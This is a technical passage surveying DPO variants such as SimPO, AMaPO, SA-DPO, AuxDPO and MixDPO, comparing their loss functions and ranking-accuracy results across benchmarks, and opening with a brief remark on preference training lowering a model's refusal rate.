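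A safety test that sampled the model's answers to unsafe requests would easily have caught the fall in its refusal rate from 74% to 33%. This kind of failure is most dangerous where developers don't test, such as on kinds of request they haven't thought of, or in intermediate models that they use only to produce training data. The experiments with Gemma and Llama show that preference training can reverse the behaviour it is meant to strengthen. But experiments on DPO alone can't establish whether this has happened in a deployed model that went through all these stages.

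## Which changes to the objective or the data recover more of the ranking?

DPO gives each pair a target that depends on the reference model, and researchers have tried changing almost every part of that target. To evaluate these changes, some check whether the policy gives the better response a higher probability, some check only the implicit reward, and some report only win rates.

### Dropping the reference model

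SimPO, the variant by Meng and colleagues, takes the reference model out of the loss, and its ranking errors go with it. Let $s$ be $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token:

$$s = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(s - C).$$

The target margin $C$ is a positive number that the developer chooses, and it is the same for every pair.

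After length normalisation, a pair is in the right order when $s$ is above zero, or equivalently when its loss is below $\log(1 + e^C)$. With $C = 1$, this threshold is 1.31 for every pair, however badly the starting model ranked it. The training signal also lasts longer than in DPO. When the two responses have equal scores, the gradient weight is still $\sigma(C) = 0.73$, whereas in DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.0067 if the preferred response started 50 nats behind.

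The target margin makes the policy overconfident. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the better response, and the data include votes on both sides. With a target margin of $C = 1$, the loss is lowest at $s = 1.78$, which corresponds to 86% of raters preferring that response. Without a target margin, the loss is lowest at $s = 1.10$, which matches the true 75%. In both cases, the policy ranks the majority's choice first.

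Deng and colleagues compared DPO, SimPO and their own method, AMaPO. Each cell gives the three percentages in that order. The first three result columns show ranking accuracy, and "sources" are the models that wrote the responses.

| Setup | *RM-Bench* average | UltraFeedback, familiar prompts and sources | UltraFeedback, new prompts and sources | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
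| Mistral 7B, base | 55.8 / 56.5 / 58.1 | 69.7 / 78.0 / 79.3 | 67.4 / 75.9 / 83.0 | 15.1 / 21.5 / 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 54.6 / 56.9 / 58.6 | 64.7 / 78.1 / 77.3 | 60.3 / 76.3 / 76.9 | 18.2 / 22.0 / 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 53.2 / 54.9 / 55.5 | 82.2 / 81.4 / 82.9 | 72.9 / 85.6 / 90.9 | 26.8 / 32.1 / 34.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 53.4 / 55.7 / 56.5 | 79.2 / 84.5 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 93.2 / 94.3 | 40.3 / 44.7 / 46.1 |

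SimPO beat DPO on *RM-Bench* in every setup, but by no more than 2.3 points. In the Llama 3 base setup, SimPO correctly ranked only 23.3% of the hard pairs, in which the better response has the worse style, and DPO ranked 15.0%. SimPO scored about four points lower than DPO on the easy pairs. It therefore relies on style a little less than DPO does.

The differences on UltraFeedback are much larger, but part of them may come from the scoring. Deng and colleagues score each pair with the method's own formula, which uses total log-probabilities for DPO and averages for SimPO. Totals penalise long responses. For the tests on unfamiliar data, they paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with the lowest-rated one. These pairs are easier than ordinary ones, which may be why some scores rise on that data.

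Mohri and Zhong found similar accuracy for SimPO with Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. It ranked 78.0% of pairs correctly when the responses differed more in meaning and 72.2% when they were more alike. These are length-normalised ranking accuracies if Mohri and Zhong scored SimPO by its own reward. Both figures are well above the 60% that few models exceeded in Chen and colleagues' tests.

SimPO may not account for all of the ranking accuracy, because Deng and colleagues mention that models sometimes ranked pairs well before preference training, especially in the instruct setups.

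### Pushing harder on badly ranked pairs

AMaPO keeps SimPO's score $s$ but gives each pair its own margin, to counter the fading gradient on misranked pairs. In each batch of training pairs, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $d$ of the scores. Then

$$\gamma = \max\left(\frac{\mu - s}{d}\,\mu,\; 0\right), \qquad h = \begin{cases}\beta e^{\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } \gamma = 0\end{cases}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AMaPO}} = -\log\sigma(s - h).$$

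Training treats $h$ as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by shrinking its own target. The table shows the gradient weights for a batch with $\mu = 0.3$ and $d = 0.6$, using $\beta = 3$ for AMaPO and $C = 1$ for SimPO.

| Score $s$ | SimPO weight | AMaPO margin | AMaPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.23 |

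The margin jumps from zero to more than $\beta$ as soon as a score drops below the batch mean. In effect, AMaPO sorts pairs into two groups and trains much harder on the lower one. A pair with a score of 0.2 can therefore get a large margin even though it is already in the right order. If the mean is negative, the formula gives extra margin only to pairs *above* the mean, the reverse of the intended effect. That could happen early in training, when a model may rank about half of the pairs wrongly.

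AMaPO's accuracy is 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than SimPO's on *RM-Bench*. On familiar UltraFeedback pairs, it is higher in two setups and lower in two. The clearest gains, 5 to 7 points, are for Mistral on new prompts and sources.

It is hard to tell which part of AMaPO produces these gains, because Deng and colleagues measured win rates, but not ranking accuracy, when they removed its components one at a time. In the Llama 3 base setup, every removal lowered the length-controlled win rate. In the instruct setup, removing the zero margin for high-scoring pairs raised it from 46.1% to 48.6%, although the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Deng and colleagues describe the full combination as essential, but the instruct results only partly support this.

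The results also seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that putting extra weight on misranked pairs lowered win rates. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward to decide which pairs were misranked, while AMaPO uses the policy's own average log-probabilities.

### Margins that depend on meaning

SA-DPO keeps DPO's reward margin $m$ and subtracts a target that grows with the distance $\Delta$ between the two responses:

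$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \tau\,\Delta(y_w, y_l)\big).$$

A developer can measure the distance between two responses by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. As alternatives, Mohri and Zhong suggest counting the edits between the responses (for code) or taking the difference between their scores under a trusted reward model. With $\tau = 2$, two paraphrases at distance 0.05 have a target of 0.1, and two unrelated answers at distance 0.8 have a target of 1.6.

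SA-DPO keeps the reference model in the loss, so it doesn't remove the obstacle that the reference model creates for the policy's own ranking. The DPO and SA-DPO accuracies in the next table are probably reward accuracies, so they aren't strictly comparable with SimPO's. All three methods used Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
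| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

With Qwen2.5 7B and a different dataset, SA-DPO scored about one point higher than SimPO on both halves. Mohri and Zhong also tested the Qwen models on conversational prompts, where PairRM, a model that compares two responses, ranked SA-DPO's answers above DPO's 58.5% of the time.

SA-DPO's largest gain over DPO occurs where their losses differ least. When two responses are nearly identical, SA-DPO's target margin is close to zero, so its loss is almost the same as DPO's. The same problem arises in Mohri and Zhong's test on 100 near-synonymous pairs, where SA-DPO reached an average reward margin of 6.3, compared with 1.7 for DPO. They attribute this to DPO forcing a margin on synonyms, but standard DPO has no target margin. Something else must account for much of the difference, such as the training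 settings or distances larger than the description implies.

They also recommend losses that grow faster as a pair's margin $m$ falls. With a target margin of 1, the cubic hinge loss is $\max(0, 2 - m)^3$. Its gradient is 16 times as strong at $m = -2$ as at $m = 1$, compared with 1.9 times for the logistic loss with the same target. On HH-RLHF, final accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge.

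If annotators disagreed as often as they usually do, no model could match 99.7% of new human votes, so these accuracies were almost certainly measured on the training pairs. If so, the model trained with the cubic hinge loss learned nearly every label, including the wrong ones.

### Keeping the preferred response likely

DPO-Positive, a variant from 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

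$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\log\sigma\left(m - \beta\lambda\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right).$$

If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 20 nats and that of the dispreferred one by 30, the reward margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1 and the DPO loss is 0.31. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty subtracts 10 from the margin and raises the loss to about 9. Training can then reduce the loss quickly only by making the preferred response likely again.

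Once the preferred response returns to its original probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. The penalty therefore controls how the gap widens but doesn't make it easier to correct a large error in the reference model's ranking.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* compares DPO-Positive with DPO on three models, using *RewardBench 2* and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions with up to ten options each, and the right option counts as the preferred response and a wrong one as the dispreferred response. The accuracy measure is close to ranking accuracy. DPO-Positive did better than DPO in 8 of the 12 comparisons and worse in 4, so it doesn't reliably improve the ranking.

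### Auxiliary variables

AuxDPO, the method that *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proposes, is for policies that can't express the true reward. It gives every response in the training data an adjustable number $\delta$ and adds the difference to the reward margin. For $n$ pairs, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(m_i + \delta_{w,i} - \delta_{l,i}\big) + \lambda\left\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_{w,i}\,g_{w,i} + \delta_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}\big)\right\|^2,$$

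where $g$ is the gradient of the reference model's log-probability for that response. Without the second term, the extra variables could explain all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty limits them to patterns of reward that, near the reference model, wouldn't change which policy RLHF would choose.

In the example with three responses, the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, but the policy can only produce implicit rewards of the form $t$, $-t$ and 0. The penalty forces A and B to have the same $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C, then $t = -0.5$ reproduces all three true rewards. Every comparison now fits exactly, so it no longer matters how often raters made each one. With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives B a probability of 51%, C 31% and A 19%. B comes first even with the unequal counts that led DPO to put it last. C is still ahead of A because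 no value of $t$ produces the full correct order.

The next table shows results after training on UltraFeedback. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the model before preference training.

| Model | Test | DPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | *RewardBench 2* | +14.3 | +19.9 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | *RewardBench 2* | +14.1 | +18.8 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | *RewardBench 2* | −8.2 | −6.3 | +18.4 |
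| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | +8.2 | +6.1 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | +6.3 | +4.2 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +11.3 | +17.8 | +22.2 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in the six comparisons where the training and test data came from the same benchmark. It improved generated answers as well. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

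A 14-point rise on exam questions is surprisingly large for a change to the loss on general preference data, and the tables don't include error ranges. The results also don't establish that the theory behind AuxDPO explains why it works. The extra variables are specific to individual responses, so they could also offset labelling mistakes that would otherwise move the policy in the wrong direction.

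### Grades and complete orders

Developers have tried several ways of training on graded preferences. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 tried target margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Others multiplied the loss by a number for each grade or converted the grades into probabilities. Each method requires someone to pick the numbers by hand.

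Afsharrad and colleagues instead train a reward model that learns the boundaries between grades from the data. If the reward difference is $s$, and the boundaries of a grade are $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{high}}$, the probability of that grade is

$$\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - s).$$

If "slightly better" covers differences between 0.5 and 1.5, the loss for that label is lowest at a difference of exactly 1 and rises beyond it. The grade therefore limits how far training pushes the pair apart. With only a single vote, a standard Bradley–Terry loss would push the same pair apart without limit.

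Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time on held-out data. A prediction that is one level off can turn "slightly better" into a tie, so this figure isn't a ranking accuracy. The models are also separate reward models, so the result doesn't show how a policy would rank the responses.

Grades have a weakness, which is that two people can agree on the better response and still use the scale differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. During training, the current reward margin of the weaker pair becomes the target for the stronger one:

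$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - \mathrm{clip}(m_{\text{weak}})\big),$$

where clipping keeps the target between zero and a fixed maximum. The model can't lower the loss by reversing the weaker pair, because training treats the target as a constant.

An experiment tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare by strength, with labels derived from UltraFeedback's ratings. In one, every pair was the stronger preference equally often. With this method, Llama 3.2 3B's test accuracy was about 8 points above the nearest competitor, and higher than with a version of DPO that used the rating gaps as margins. Accuracy improved on pairs with small rating gaps but fell on pairs with large ones.

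The other way was to draw comparisons at random, so that pairs with large rating gaps took the stronger role more often. This lowered ranking accuracy, but the predicted margins matched the rating gaps better, and Chittepu and colleagues report that this version tends to generate better responses. These tests score pairs by the implicit reward, so they don't show how the policy itself ranks them.

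For complete orders, the DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the Plackett–Luce model is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\hat r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(y_j)}},$$

with the $K$ responses numbered from best to worst. At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so the loss for four responses is $\log 24 \approx 3.18$. Training then moves the implicit rewards towards the annotated order. A listwise loss uses all the comparisons among the responses, but it has the same limitation as the pairwise one, because the policy's own order still depends on the reference model.

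How much of the complete order these changes would recover is unknown, because Deng et al., Mohri and Zhong, and Chittepu et al. all measured only pairs.

### Which pairs to train on

Pairs with similar ratings are harder to learn and more likely to have wrong labels, so some developers remove them. Pang and colleagues argue for keeping them but using them differently. Their method, MixDPO, starts with the pairs that have the largest rating gaps and trains on them with DPO. When the gap is below 0.5, it switches to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. On UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs fall below that threshold.

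The table compares MixDPO with DPO trained on all pairs and with SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs. All three used Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

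MixDPO did best on three of the four measures and worst on Arena-Hard, another win-rate benchmark. Pang and colleagues say the fine-tuning stage counteracts overlong responses, but MixDPO's raw win rate is 22 points above its length-controlled one, compared with a 7-point gap for DPO. That suggests the judge was still favoring longer responses.

A more controlled test gave every model the same DPO training on easy pairs, then either continued with DPO on the difficult ones, stopped, or switched to fine-tuning. With a cut-off of 0.5, fine-tuning gave the best length-controlled win rate. But with a cut-off of 1, its win rate fell to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO, and with a cut-off of 1.5 it was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

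These results are all win rates, and MixDPO isn't really a way to recover more of the ranking, because its fine-tuning stage doesn't teach the model the order of the difficult pairs. The poor results at higher cut-offs suggest that the order of many pairs with modest rating gaps is still worth learning.

There is less evidence for other changes to the data. Balancing the comparison counts has helped only in a constructed example. Yuan and colleagues tried stronger reference models, but these still made many errors. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, fresh samples improved the responses but not the accuracy on fixed pairs.

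In the instruct setups tested by Deng and colleagues, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and PairRM picked the best and worst. DPO ranked familiar pairs more accurately in these setups than in the base setups, but its *RM-Bench* scores were slightly lower. Training a model on its own text may help it rank similar text without helping it rank other text, although the setups also differ in their starting models.

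### What the changes cost

| Method | Reference model in the loss? | What it needs that DPO doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | No | A target margin |
| AMaPO | No | Score statistics for each batch |
| SA-DPO | Yes | A measure of distance between responses |
| DPO-Positive | Yes | A penalty strength |
| AuxDPO | Yes | Two extra variables per pair and the reference model's gradients |
| Preference over preferences | Yes | Comparisons between pairs, and one more pass through a model |
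| MixDPO | Yes, for easy pairs | A rating for each response |

The methods that correct errors most strongly are also the most vulnerable to bad labels, because the loss treats a mislabelled pair the same way as a pair the policy has misranked. AMaPO keeps the pair's weight near 1 as long as the pair's score stays below the batch mean, and the cubic hinge's gradient grows as the policy more strongly favours the response labelled worse. DPO's fading gradient is a disadvantage on correct labels, but it limits how far the policy moves to fit a wrong one.

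SimPO and AMaPO also have no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. When Deng and colleagues raised AMaPO's $\beta$, the differences between preferred and dispreferred responses became more uniform, but the preferred responses became less likely.

### Do the gains hold up in other hands?

Most of these results come from the developers of the winning method. SimPO is the best-tested exception because later groups used it as a baseline. It usually had higher accuracy than DPO in tests by Deng and colleagues and by Mohri and Zhong, who had no reason to favour it. Its advantage in win rate is less certain. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rejudge the responses of the DPO and SimPO models that SimPO's developers had released. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with DPO first and SimPO second.

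| Setup | Deng and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% / 22.0% | 9.4% / 6.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% / 21.5% | 5.1% / 4.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% / 44.7% | 19.5% / 24.7% |

SimPO kept its lead only in the instruct setup. Pang and colleagues also trained models with both methods themselves in two other settings. With Qwen2.5 7B, the methods scored almost the same (2.4% for DPO and 2.3% for SimPO). With Llama 3 8B on a smaller dataset, SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate (7.1% against 2.9%), but DPO had the higher raw win rate (12.2% against 5.8%). Changing the judge or the data can therefore change which method scores higher.

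The mixed results for DPO-Positive against DPO also come from researchers who didn't develop DPO-Positive. Among the groups discussed here, only the developers of AMaPO, SA-DPO, AuxDPO and MixDPO tested those four methods. They used different data and defined accuracy differently, so their scores can't be used to rank the four by how much of the ranking in the training data they recover.
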